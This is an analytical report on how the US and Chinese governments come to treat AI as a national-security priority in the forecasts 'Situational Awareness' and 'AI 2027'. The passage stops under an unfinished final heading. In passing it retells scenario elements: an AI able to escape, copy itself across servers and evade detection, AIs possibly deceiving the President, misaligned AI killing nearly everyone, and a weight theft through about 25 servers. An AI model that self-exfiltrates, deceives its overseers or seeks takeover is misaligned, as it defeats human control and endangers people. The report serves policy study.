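# How Governments Wake Up to AI Without a Disaster in Situational Awareness and AI 2027

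## What are the two scenarios, and what counts as a government waking up?

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* forecast how very advanced AI might arrive within a few years and how governments would respond. In both, the United States at first treats AI as one technology among many, then comes to see it as central to national security and helps run its development. China makes a similar shift. Neither forecast requires an AI catastrophe to happen before these changes.

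*Situational Awareness* (2024) is a 165-page series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, published on 4 June. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on the Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. By later that month he was running an investment firm focused on advanced AI, according to Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), so he had a financial as well as a reputational stake in his AI forecasts. The title refers to his claim that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and in the AI companies, understand what is coming. He forecasts human-level AI by 2027, and far stronger AI after that, based on trends in computing power and algorithms. In the fourth chapter, he expects the US government to lead an AI effort, which he calls The Project, by 2027 or 2028.

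*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) covers similar ground as a story, told mostly month by month, with dates and numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to do scenario planning at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit behind it, the AI Futures Project, after leaving the company. The story, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent. In October 2027 it splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them livelier. Co-author Eli Lifland said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wrote it because plenty of people talked about an AI takeover but hardly anyone had worked through one in detail. According to Axios' *First look*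 (2026), Vice President JD Vance read it.

### AI that does AI research

Both forecasts assume that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, companies will use them to build better AI, and progress will accelerate until AI is far more capable than people. The mathematician I. J. Good described this idea in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion".

The process starts with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, defines as technology that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people. *AI 2027* uses "superintelligence" to mean a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task, including physics and military strategy.

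In the second chapter of *Situational Awareness*, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms make AI about half an order of magnitude (roughly three times) more efficient each year, or 100,000 times over ten years. He also estimates that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, when a leading company employed a few hundred at the time he wrote. Research would not go a million times faster, because the experiments needed to test ideas would use the same scarce chips. Aschenbrenner argues that it would still go ten times faster, fitting a decade of algorithmic progress into a year, because automated researchers would make fewer mistakes and choose their experiments better.

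*AI 2027* tracks the same process with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 10 in June 2027 and about 50 that September. Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from added computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times as fast. OpenBrain goes from an AI that can replace its best programmers in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. Aschenbrenner's version is slower, with AGI around 2027 and superintelligence by 2030. The pace determines how long a government has between the first evidence it can't easily dismiss and the arrival of systems it may be unable to control.

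Espionage features prominently in both works because a trained model consists of its weights, the numbers produced by training, and whoever copies them has the model. In *AI 2027*, Chinese agents steal the weights, a file of about three terabytes, by copying them out through some 25 servers in under two hours. Aschenbrenner calls the weights of a superintelligent system "literally a copy of superintelligence". A spy who learns only a company's algorithmic secrets still has to find the chips and train a model.

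### Forecasts, with some advocacy mixed in

In *Situational Awareness*' chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will take charge whether or not anyone likes it, and writes that "my main claim is not normative, but descriptive". He does not always keep to that distinction. The same chapter argues at length that The Project is the only sane option, and the closing chapter sets out a creed, "AGI realism", which includes the tenet that America must lead. The New Atlantis, in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, fairly describes him as both calling for and expecting a new Manhattan Project. Because he wants the outcome he predicts, the steps in his argument deserve a little more scrutiny.

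*AI 2027* keeps prediction and recommendation further apart. It states that "our goal is predictive accuracy" and warns that even the happier slowdown ending is not a recommended course. The AI Futures Project published its recommendation separately, as *AI 2040*, in July 2026. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write what it thought most likely on the large questions, including government involvement, and that many of the finer details are individually improbable.

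Lifland also described a problem with writing a scenario this way. Suppose a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. An author who always writes down the most likely course of events will leave it out every time, yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The team tried to correct for this, but Lifland thinks it probably did not go far enough. An AI accident or attack is the sort of event that a scenario written this way would omit, so the absence of a catastrophe before the government wakes up in *AI 2027* is only weak evidence that the team thought one unlikely.

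When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was the team's single most likely year, but its median forecasts were later. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. The team's timelines lengthened after publication, then shortened again in 2026. One milestone the team tracks is when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again.

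### Four steps to an awakening

Many plans for governing advanced AI assume a government that is already willing to do something unusual. In *AI 2040*, Washington and Beijing together hold off superintelligence for ten years. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) starts with the US government taking direct control of AGI development and works out what would make such a project safer. Licensing schemes for the most capable models require less, but they still need a legislature that cares. A common hope is that an accident or attack will be bad enough to persuade governments to act. But such an incident may be the very thing a plan exists to prevent, and it may come too late or never. If *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* are right, governments could move well before any such incident, and people with plans would have less time to prepare them than they think.

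In this report, a government wakes up when it starts treating AI as a top national-security matter and takes unusual action. A speech or a new advisory board doesn't count. For that to happen, officials have to receive evidence, believe it, decide on a response and carry it out.

A state can stall at any of these points. Suppose a company discovers that its newest model can break into the control systems of most power grids, and it tells a testing office in the capital. The office might file the result with forty others, so that no minister ever hears of it. The energy minister might hear of it but take it for a sales pitch. She might believe it, but the cabinet could then spend months arguing over whether to restrict the model or buy it. Or the cabinet might order the company to lock the model down within thirty days, but no agency has anyone with the skills to check whether it did. All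 four cases look the same to the public because nothing happens, but a better briefing would help in only some of them.

In *AI 2027*, AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities after OpenBrain briefs officials on an unreleased model in February 2027. The President considers options up to full nationalization, but holds off on major action and adds some security requirements to a contract. By the standard used here, the government is only partly awake, because officials have received the evidence and largely believed it but have not yet done anything out of the ordinary.

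A government that wakes up to AI may still choose unwisely. In one of AI 2027's two endings, the government is fully alert to AI and responds by racing faster.

### Five possible triggers

The evidence can reach officials by several routes, and the route affects who wakes up.

| Trigger | Who learns of it first | Use in the two works |
|---|---|---|
| Public capability jump: a release or demonstration that anyone can see | Everyone, at about the same time | Aschenbrenner expects a run of them; OpenBrain releases a cheap, highly capable model in *AI 2027* |
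| Private briefing: a company or agency shows officials what the public can't see | A small circle, usually around the head of government | Closed briefings in Congress in Aschenbrenner; OpenBrain's presentation to the National Security Council in *AI 2027* |
| Intelligence report: news of what a rival state is doing | Security officials | Discovery of Chinese infiltration in Aschenbrenner; theft of weights in *AI 2027* |
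| Leaked document: an insider passes internal evidence to the press | The public and legislators, together with officials outside the circle | A safety memo that reaches the New York Times in *AI 2027* |
| Catastrophe: AI causes mass casualties or very large damage | Everyone | Neither work needs one before the government acts |

A briefing can alert a president while the legislature and foreign allies remain unaware. In *AI 2027*, this lasts for months, until the leak alerts Congress and the allies all at once and angers them. Intelligence reports work differently because they are more about an adversary than about AI. An official who thinks superintelligence is science fiction can still be furious that China has stolen something valuable from an American company. Espionage is therefore a powerful trigger but a slightly misleading one, because a government may respond to the theft by improving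 security without ever considering the harder question of what it is protecting.

The categories overlap somewhat. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's own monitoring software detects the theft and the company tells the White House, so the "intelligence report" is close to a private briefing. Triggers can also accumulate. Aschenbrenner expects a growing consensus among scientists, executives and officials, with shocks along the way, and his forecast doesn't depend on any single event.

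### What "without a disaster" allows

"Without a disaster" refers only to how governments begin to wake up, not to how the scenarios end. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended) kills nearly everyone in 2030, long after the government has taken an interest.

Catastrophe here means mass casualties or very large damage caused by AI. The theft of weights in *AI 2027* doesn't meet that definition, though it leads to retaliatory cyberattacks and military movements around Taiwan. One could fairly object that the theft is a security disaster, and that the scenario therefore does rely on a disaster. The order of events partly answers this objection, since AI has already become a higher priority for the President before the theft. Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten likewise has the government waking up "potentially" because it sees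 what AI could do in cyberwarfare. But the tougher measures, such as placing military and intelligence personnel on OpenBrain's security team, come after the theft. Espionage also matters in *Situational Awareness*, where Aschenbrenner thinks the exposure of Chinese infiltration is fairly likely to be a major factor in the final push.

Frightening demonstrations are the other borderline case. Aschenbrenner expects "genuinely terrifying" ones, perhaps of an AI that helps novices make bioweapons or one that hacks critical systems on its own. In *AI 2027*, an outside evaluator retrains OpenBrain's public model on biological weapons data and finds it alarmingly good at guiding amateurs. Nobody dies in that test, so it counts as a warning shot, an event that reveals a danger before the worst happens, and not as a disaster. If a model took down a hospital network during an uncontrolled demonstration,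 that would still be a warning shot if it caused a few hours of disruption, but not if it caused hundreds of deaths.

Job losses also don't count as a disaster, because they build up gradually and the definition is meant for sudden, large-scale harm. They do feed public anger in *AI 2027*, where 10,000 people protest in Washington in late 2026. A war between great powers would be a disaster, but not necessarily one caused by AI. Aschenbrenner thinks a major war is possible, but he expects the government to mobilize even if the world is lucky enough to avoid one.

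## How does Washington come to act in Situational Awareness?

In Aschenbrenner's forecast, Washington acts once scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is close. They come to agree because AI keeps improving in ways that people outside the field can see. Frightening demonstrations and the exposure of Chinese spying speed this up. He covers this in a few pages of the chapter on The Project and calls it "an extremely abbreviated account".

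The table lists the steps in roughly the order Situational Awareness gives them. A capability milestone is a recognizable advance in what AI systems can do, such as taking over a programmer's job.

| Step | When he expects it | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| Leaps in AI on the scale of 2023 | Yearly | Capability milestones |
| AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025 or 2026 | Capability milestone |
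| AI earns big tech companies over $100 billion a year, and the first companies reach $10 trillion valuations | 2025 or 2026, valuations soon after | Economic signs of capability |
| AI agents widely automate software engineering | 2027 or 2028 | Capability milestone |
| Scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is near | Gradually, no date | Change in belief |
| First "genuinely terrifying demonstrations" | No date | Warning shots |
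| Discovery that China has infiltrated the AI labs | No date | Closer to a warning shot, but about espionage |
| Washington's mood turns somber | Around 2026 or 2027 | Change in belief |
| The Project is under way | Between late 2026 and 2028 | Government action |

Situational Awareness can date the milestones because it extrapolates them from trends. It gives no dates for the demonstrations, the discovery of spies, or the consensus, although every later step depends on the consensus.

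Situational Awareness does not put the events that alarm Washington in a strict order. The mood there turns somber around 2026 or 2027, possibly before AI agents have taken over much software work. Aschenbrenner introduces the agents with the words "if that's not enough", so he seems to think that the revenues and the PhD-level problem-solving might alarm officials by themselves.

### Leaps that outsiders can see

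Aschenbrenner uses 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, to gauge how fast politics can change. That year, AGI went from a topic people were embarrassed to raise to the subject of Senate hearings and summits of world leaders. He thinks a couple more years like it would make drastic policies easy to discuss.

Aschenbrenner expects each new generation of models to surprise people, even though the underlying progress is smooth. A company spends a year or more preparing a generation, while the public sees little and commentators declare that progress has stalled. Then the new model comes out and people see all the progress at once. One of his examples is the economist Bryan Caplan, who gave GPT-3.5 a D on a midterm exam and bet in January 2023 that no AI would earn an A on his midterms by 2029. GPT-4 came out two months later and got an A.

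Aschenbrenner also supported his prediction about PhDs with a benchmark called GPQA, a set of very hard biology, chemistry and physics questions. In mid-2024 the best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored about 60%, while people with PhDs in the relevant field scored about 80%. He expected models to close that gap within one or two model generations.

The revenue forecast matters in Washington because many more senators follow the stock market than follow AI benchmarks such as GPQA. Aschenbrenner supposes that one big company's AI products bring in $10 billion a year in early 2025 and that the figure doubles every six months. It would then reach $80 billion around the middle of 2026 and pass $100 billion soon afterwards. As a check, he imagines a third of Microsoft Office's roughly 350 million paid subscribers paying $100 a month for an AI add-on, which comes to about $140 billion a year. The podcaster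 Dwarkesh Patel, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview released on the same day as the essays, objected that this was a lot to expect from a third of Office users. Aschenbrenner replied that a few hours of extra productivity a month would justify the price for an average office worker.

At that level, AI would be the largest source of revenue for some of America's largest companies, and he thinks the first $10 trillion company might follow. Investors would then spread the news to people who had ignored the technology, much as the market crash of early 2020 made many take Covid seriously. The construction would also be hard to miss. He told Patel that the largest training cluster would draw about one gigawatt in 2026, as much as a big nuclear reactor produces, and ten gigawatts in 2028, more than most US states use.

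Situational Awareness acknowledges in a footnote that revenue could lag behind capability. Companies have to rearrange their work to get much out of a chatbot, and that takes years. An agent that works like a remote employee requires much less rearranging, because a manager can hand it a project and wait for a draft. Revenue might stay modest for a while and then jump. This matters more for the forecast than the footnote suggests, because an official who judges AI by its effect on the economy could see nothing alarming until agents could already speed up AI research.

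### From a few hundred people to a consensus

These leaps lead to government action as more people come to agree that AGI, and superintelligence after it, is near. Aschenbrenner says that "gradually, a consensus will form" as trends on a graph turn into working systems. He compares this to the atomic bomb, which he thinks the US government took seriously once most of the relevant scientists did.

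Situational Awareness says little about how belief would spread from the AI labs to the cabinet. It mentions "backroom Congressional briefings" but doesn't identify who gives them or explain why legislators would believe a company with something to sell. The atomic bomb project is also an awkward model, because Situational Awareness expects Congress to pay for the AI project but notes that Congress was kept out of the earlier one. Building a consensus that includes Congress would mean convincing far more people than a group of physicists and a president's advisers.

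Officials would also have to believe that a lead in AI could decide a war, not just that AI can write software and earn a fortune. Aschenbrenner argues that it could, because an intelligence explosion would produce superintelligence able to do decades of military research in a few years. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with perhaps 20 to 30 years' technological lead destroyed a large Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours and lost 292 people. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. An official who accepts the revenue figures but finds this reasoning far-fetched would see AI as an important industry, and might respond with subsidies and export promotion.

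Patel objected that plenty of businesses have $100 billion in revenue and nobody stays up all night over them. Aschenbrenner called this "a really key question" and answered that a few more years like 2023 would keep changing minds. Patel then said a national AI effort would be harder to rally behind than beating the Nazis, because it could raise energy prices, automate people's jobs, anger climate campaigners and enrich big technology companies. Aschenbrenner replied that a lot depends on how strongly people feel what is happening, and that the national security establishment thinks very seriously about competition with China. His point about the security establishment is fair, but it doesn't explain why a member of Congress with angry constituents would vote to fund a national effort.

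Some evidence suggests the idea could spread in Washington. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure such an effort, notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". So an official body raised Aschenbrenner's question earlier than he predicted. But a recommendation is easy to make, and he predicted fear as well as discussion.

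### Warning shots

Aschenbrenner expects the first "genuinely terrifying demonstrations" to arrive while the consensus is forming. Demonstrations of AI helping with bioweapons or hacking autonomously, such as by breaking into a water utility's controls, would show officials that someone could get hurt. Earlier leaps, such as a model beating physicists at physics, show them only that AI is capable, and may well please them.

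The essay doesn't explain who would stage such a demonstration or how officials would come to see it. Aschenbrenner told Patel that AI companies' safety policies, under which they test models for dangerous abilities, are useful for "flashing the warning signs when we're close". These tests would produce alarming evidence without a disaster if the companies look for it and pass it on.

Aschenbrenner is less consistent about the spies. In his story of how Washington wakes up, the discovery that China has infiltrated the labs is "inevitable", but it only "perhaps" causes a big stir. Later, in the section on security, he thinks it fairly likely to be a major factor in the final push. He assumes that the infiltration is easy. He says thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, the labs did almost no background checks, and researchers discussed their work at parties.

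In 2024, before *Situational Awareness* appeared, the US attorney general announced the arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google. By Aschenbrenner's account, the man pasted the code into a notes app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them without Google noticing at the time. The case led to a prosecution, but Aschenbrenner still complained that nobody was treating AI secrets like defense secrets. The following year, *America's Superintelligence Project* described all the leading American labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (referring to the Chinese Communist Party). That allegation is weaker than a theft the FBI can document, but the Google case suggests that even a documented theft alarms officials only if they already believe the stolen material is valuable. If so, espionage does much more to speed up an existing consensus than to create one.

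Aschenbrenner concedes that much depends on how and when a consensus emerges, and on "key warning shots". He also expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted". If the timing depends on warning shots he can't predict, his range of late 2026 to 2028 for The Project rests on little more than his expectations about the technology.

### Why Beijing would wake up too

In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", Aschenbrenner expects the same evidence to wake up China's leaders. Most of it is public, so they can see each year's new models, the early automation of programmers, the fast-growing revenues, the $10 trillion valuations and the giant data centers as easily as Washington can. He expects them to draw the same conclusion about what falling behind would mean for their national power.

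In mid-2024, Aschenbrenner thought the CCP "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning that it did not yet believe AGI was near and act accordingly. This was his main comfort about security, because the labs only had to stay ahead of the effort Chinese spies were actually making. He thought that once China's leaders woke up to AGI, they would devote billions of dollars and thousands of people to stealing American AI. He told Patel that he probably wouldn't be discussing the subject in public if the labs could resist ordinary economic espionage, because he didn't want to wake the CCP any further.

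Situational Awareness compares China to Google, which looked far behind when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and was competing hard a year and a half later. It argues that China could catch up by building more and by stealing the algorithms. It notes that Chinese chips cost only two or three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, and that in a decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has. It also argues that American algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as having a computing cluster ten to a hundred times larger, and that little was stopping China from taking them.

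The forecast in Situational Awareness contains a feedback loop between the two governments. If China wakes up to AI, it builds faster and spies more, which gives American officials a rival program to worry about and more break-ins to discover. Situational Awareness includes both in its account of how Washington becomes frightened. The loop can start from either side, so an awakening is somewhat more likely than if each government had to be persuaded separately. Neither government would need to think about the technology itself, since each could react to the other.

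Patel also doubted that the Chinese government would wake up to AI. He pictured a 60-year-old party official who hears that Microsoft's Copilot has improved and must decide whether to shift a whole country's production into data centers. Aschenbrenner replied that the systems would by then be far more than an improved Copilot. In the essay, he also allows that Beijing might be incompetent, or might see AI as a threat to the party and smother it with regulation, but he wouldn't count on either. He offers no evidence about what Chinese leaders believed. He infers that Beijing will notice because Washington will, and because Beijing has at least as much to lose.

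### What The Project would look like

Aschenbrenner borrows the name from the Manhattan Project, but he doesn't expect the army to employ AI researchers directly, although he doesn't rule it out. He thinks the government would work with AI companies roughly as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private firms that build what the military orders. The most concrete arrangement he describes is a joint venture between the big cloud computing companies, the AI labs and the government, perhaps set up through defense contracts.

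Aschenbrenner says the labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He has in mind the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which no law required but which a company would have found awkward to refuse. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. He thinks they would need data centers cut off from the internet and guarded like military bases, constant monitoring of staff, limits on their freedom to leave, and a rule that several people must approve before anyone runs any code. His best support for the view that companies can't do this alone is one security expert's estimate that even a private crash program would probably not stop China from stealing the weights if China made the theft its top priority.

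In Situational Awareness, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. The essay puts the Manhattan and Apollo programs at 0.4% of GDP in their peak years, or about $100 billion a year today, and forecasts $1 trillion of AI investment in 2027, or about 3% of GDP. It also calls for the Senate to confirm The Project's senior officials. Abroad, the United States would form a tight alliance with countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to develop superintelligence, and offer other countries a share of its peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build their own.

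Government funding is one of the weaker parts of the scenario in Situational Awareness. Elsewhere in the series, private investors pay for most of the build-out because AI is so profitable. When Patel pointed this out, Aschenbrenner agreed that companies could possibly finance even a trillion-dollar cluster, though he thought it would be tough and that the government could build it faster. If companies can finance the build-out, Congress might have little reason to appropriate trillions, and the government would lose one way to bring the labs together.

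Patel also doubted that a merger would help in a race, because at least three companies were training large models with different methods and someone would have to choose among them. Aschenbrenner pointed to Google, whose merger of its two AI divisions, Brain and DeepMind, was somewhat messy but did no lasting harm. Patel replied that those two already belonged to the same company.

In the interview, Aschenbrenner widened the range of outcomes that would fulfill his prediction. They ran from nationalization, through public-private partnerships and defense contracting, to something like Operation Warp Speed, the US program that paid drug companies to develop Covid vaccines quickly. He said that even with private labs, intelligence agencies would at least have to run security, so he and Patel were debating only the form of government involvement. Patel preferred that several companies keep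 competing, consult the national security adviser before large training runs and accept government help with security. Aschenbrenner objected by asking whether Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, would then launch the cyberattacks on Chinese data centers. The wide range of outcomes makes Aschenbrenner's prediction more likely to come true but less informative, because a merged national effort behind barbed wire would be a much bigger step than intelligence agencies running security for three competing companies.

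### Which steps he argues for

Kannegieter complained that Aschenbrenner hides his caveats behind much more definite headline claims, and that his timeline depends on "load-bearing leaps of faith." Kannegieter's main technical doubt, that language models can't reason, has held up poorly, but the complaint about caveats has held up better and applies more strongly to the politics than to the technology. Aschenbrenner supports the capability forecast with dozens of pages of trends and estimates, and the revenue forecast with a calculation that anyone can redo. He also makes a real argument that private companies can't keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. But he supports the claim that Washington will be frightened by 2026 or 2027 with only an analogy and a date.

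Aschenbrenner spends much of the chapter trying to close this gap by explaining why the government is needed. He says that no chief executive should command such a weapon, companies can't protect it, commercial rivalry makes them careless, and somebody must manage the international crisis. These are reasons why the government should act, but they don't help predict that it will unless officials share them. On that point he mostly expresses confidence, writing that he is sure "this is how the men and women in DC will look at it". His evidence is that his friends in San Francisco mostly find the idea obvious once he raises it. Axios called the series a useful synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations, and this evidence comes from the same kind of conversations.

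In the interview, Patel described a visit to Washington where people who worked on AI policy told him that nationalizing anything was very hard and that the law restricted what the government could take over. When he asked whether those limits would still hold for artificial superintelligence, they conceded that the government probably would nationalize that. Aschenbrenner called this the short summary of his view. As the story shows, his argument supports the conditional claim that a government which believes superintelligence is near will not leave it to a startup. The claim is plausible, but it leaves open when, or whether, officials will believe that superintelligence is near.

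Even if experts go on disagreeing in public while the models improve, officials could still react strongly to espionage. Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is enough to make a government project necessary. But officials who cared only about theft could order background checks, guards and government help against hackers. They would have no reason to merge the labs or spend trillions. Similarly, a terrifying demonstration might lead only to limits on who can use a dangerous model, rather than to The Project.

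Regulation is another possible response to disagreement among experts. Aschenbrenner rejects it as too slow for an intelligence explosion, but allows that it may suit a world where AI develops more gradually. Officials who don't yet expect an intelligence explosion would presumably think they live in that slower world.

Aschenbrenner told Patel that "we're not going to nationalize when it's not clear what's happening", and that his story was only the most likely version of the decade, with many ways to be wrong, including a stall in AI progress. Without a consensus, The Project wouldn't begin in 2027 or 2028. But he also claims that the government would step in if a lab actually built superintelligence. That wouldn't require agreement about forecasts, because the system would already exist. *Situational Awareness* treats this late intervention as a real possibility and a bad one. The government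 would arrive in the middle of the intelligence explosion, after spies had already taken the secrets and the weights, and would have no time to prepare its officials or build a working merged lab.

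## How do officials find out and respond in AI 2027?

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain privately tells about fifty American officials how capable AI has become. Congress, the public and most of America's allies find out from a newspaper about nine months later. Aschenbrenner expects a broad consensus to form before Washington acts. In *AI 2027*, no such consensus forms, and the White House is already badly worried while most people still disagree about how much AI matters.

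The table follows the news from one group to the next. The second column gives OpenBrain's AI R&D progress multiplier.

| Date | Multiplier | Who finds out, and how | What governments do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid 2026 | Between 1.5 and 2 | China's leader, from hawks in the Communist Party | China starts to nationalize AI research |
| January 2027 | 3 | About 50 US officials, from OpenBrain; Chinese spies inside the company | Nothing yet |
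| February 2027 | About 3 | Security officials, from a briefing on Agent-2; then the White House, from OpenBrain's report of the theft | The President puts off nationalization, then tightens security and authorizes cyberattacks |
| May 2027 | Between 4 and 10 | The President and his advisers, from a briefing on Agent-3 | Security clearances for OpenBrain's staff |
| August 2027 | 25 | The White House, from months of watching research speed up | Wiretaps, stricter export controls, contingency plans |
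| October 2027 | 50 or more | Congress, the public and allies, from a leaked memo | Subpoenas, calls for a pause, the Oversight Committee |

### China commits before Washington does

China's government wakes up first, in mid-2026. China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power, partly because of American export controls, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary distrusts software companies and would rather invest in manufacturing, but he gives in when hawks in the party warn him that China can't keep ignoring the race to AGI. He starts to nationalize AI research, first making companies share what they learn and later merging their best researchers into a group led by DeepCent. The state also creates a site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant for a giant data center and secure housing, and sends more than 80% of the country's new AI chips there.

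China's hawks worry about falling behind a rival. Their leader sees no terrifying demonstration, and AI makes OpenBrain's research at most twice as fast at this point. AI 2027 explains this awakening in less detail than any other, since a leader with strong views changes his mind within a couple of sentences. This change matters because Chinese intelligence then steps up its plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. The spies expect only one chance, so the leadership has to decide whether to take Agent-1 or wait for a better model.

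The US government moves more slowly. Late in 2026, the Defense Department begins contracting OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research, but its procurement process causes delays. The White House later uses the contract to impose security rules on OpenBrain and then to take a share in running the company.

### Fifty officials and a briefing about hacking

By January 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of its algorithmic research. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself there and avoid detection. OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, citing the danger, although it also wants to focus on its own research.

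In *AI 2027*, 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 US officials know what Agent-2 can do. Ten of the people at OpenBrain work on alignment. Fifteen of the officials are at the White House, ten each at the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the government's cybersecurity agency, and five at the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, but none are in Congress. Several Chinese spies also work on the project, often under coercion, so the Chinese government learns about Agent-2 before Congress does.

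In February, OpenBrain presents the model to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute out of self-interest. The executive branch is practically the only body that could stop the company, and it might be displeased to find out some other way. According to a footnote, Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to matter. The White House can also help OpenBrain by cutting red tape, overriding state laws and perhaps slowing its competitors. The motive is believable, but officials still depend on a company that chooses what to show them. OpenBrain had already assured the government in late 2025 that Agent-1 would refuse to help terrorists.

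Officials are most interested in Agent-2's hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, and they find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. This moves AI up to second on the administration's list of priorities, behind whatever crisis is under way. Agent-2's effect on research speed is a better guide to the year ahead, but it gets less attention because the Pentagon already has a use for hacking tools, while no department is responsible for watching for an intelligence explosion.

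Tech industry leaders advise the President against nationalizing OpenBrain, warning that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he only tightens the company's contract.

The new terms come too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2's weights. The White House then puts its own security staff into OpenBrain, and the President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. The cyberattacks do little damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power to the Tianwan site and cut it off from outside networks.

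The briefing had only partly alerted officials in Washington, but the theft gets the President to act. His measures all concern China, and none slows OpenBrain or addresses the finding that Agent-2 might survive on its own.

### What changes between May and August

By May, the President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3, which codes better and much faster than the best human programmers. They agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about what it would mean. Most other politicians, officials, academics and journalists still underestimate the pace of progress, because very few of them have access to OpenBrain's newest models and because superintelligence sounds like science fiction. Wider access alone would not make superintelligence sound more believable, since even people in the White House find it hard to take seriously in August, after months of briefings.

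The administration keeps tightening security, and everyone who works on OpenBrain's models now needs a clearance within two months. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathizers lose their roles or their jobs, the last group because they might become whistleblowers, but one spy still gets through. OpenBrain had agreed to show its models to the British government's AI testers before deployment, but Britain doesn't hear about Agent-3 because the company counts only external releases as deployment and Agent-3 is for internal use.

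In July, OpenBrain's American competitors realize they are losing and lobby for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down. They fail because the President is on the company's side. OpenBrain then announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3 that is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee.

This release is the closest thing in the story to the public leaps that Aschenbrenner relies on, but it doesn't produce agreement. Tech leaders announce that superintelligence is near, skeptics list the things the model can't do, and 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain. This disagreement seems at least as realistic as a gradual consensus. Many people see AI as a plot by big companies to take their jobs, and they have little reason to trust those companies' predictions.

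The White House grasps the intelligence explosion in August, when AI is speeding up research 25-fold. By then AIs plainly do most of the research, and officials have watched this happen over several months. An earlier doubling or tripling of research speed had been easy to dismiss as like hiring good assistants. The mood among those who know is as grim as during the worst of the Cold War. Defense officials ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenseless. The President is used to people who flatter him and later betray him, and he worries that the AIs are doing the same. OpenBrain tells him they are fully obedient.

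The president now faces a public that dislikes AI and a rival, China, that he thinks he must beat. His administration offers job training and unemployment insurance, then concentrates on the race. It tightens controls on chip exports and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees, and the wiretaps catch the last Chinese spy. It also shares some information with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and gives them limited access to Agent-3.

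Officials also prepare for things they hope not to do:

- **Seizing computing power.** Under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defense, the government could take the data centers of OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.
- **Attacking China's data centers.** The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike them physically, as a last resort.
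- **Containing a rogue AI.** A much smaller group works on this, and most officials think it unlikely. The intelligence agencies mainly fear that an escaped AI would ally itself with a foreign enemy. The group's one concrete result is an emergency shutdown system for data centers.
- **Negotiating arms control.** Diplomats consider how a treaty with China might work, but the administration would rather extend its lead. China has only 10% of the world's AI computing power and wants a deal, but its approaches to American diplomats go nowhere.

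The number of people working on each problem affects how prepared the government is when evidence of misalignment appears a few weeks later. By then it has detailed ideas about how to beat China, and it has an off switch for AI.

### What the leaked memo adds

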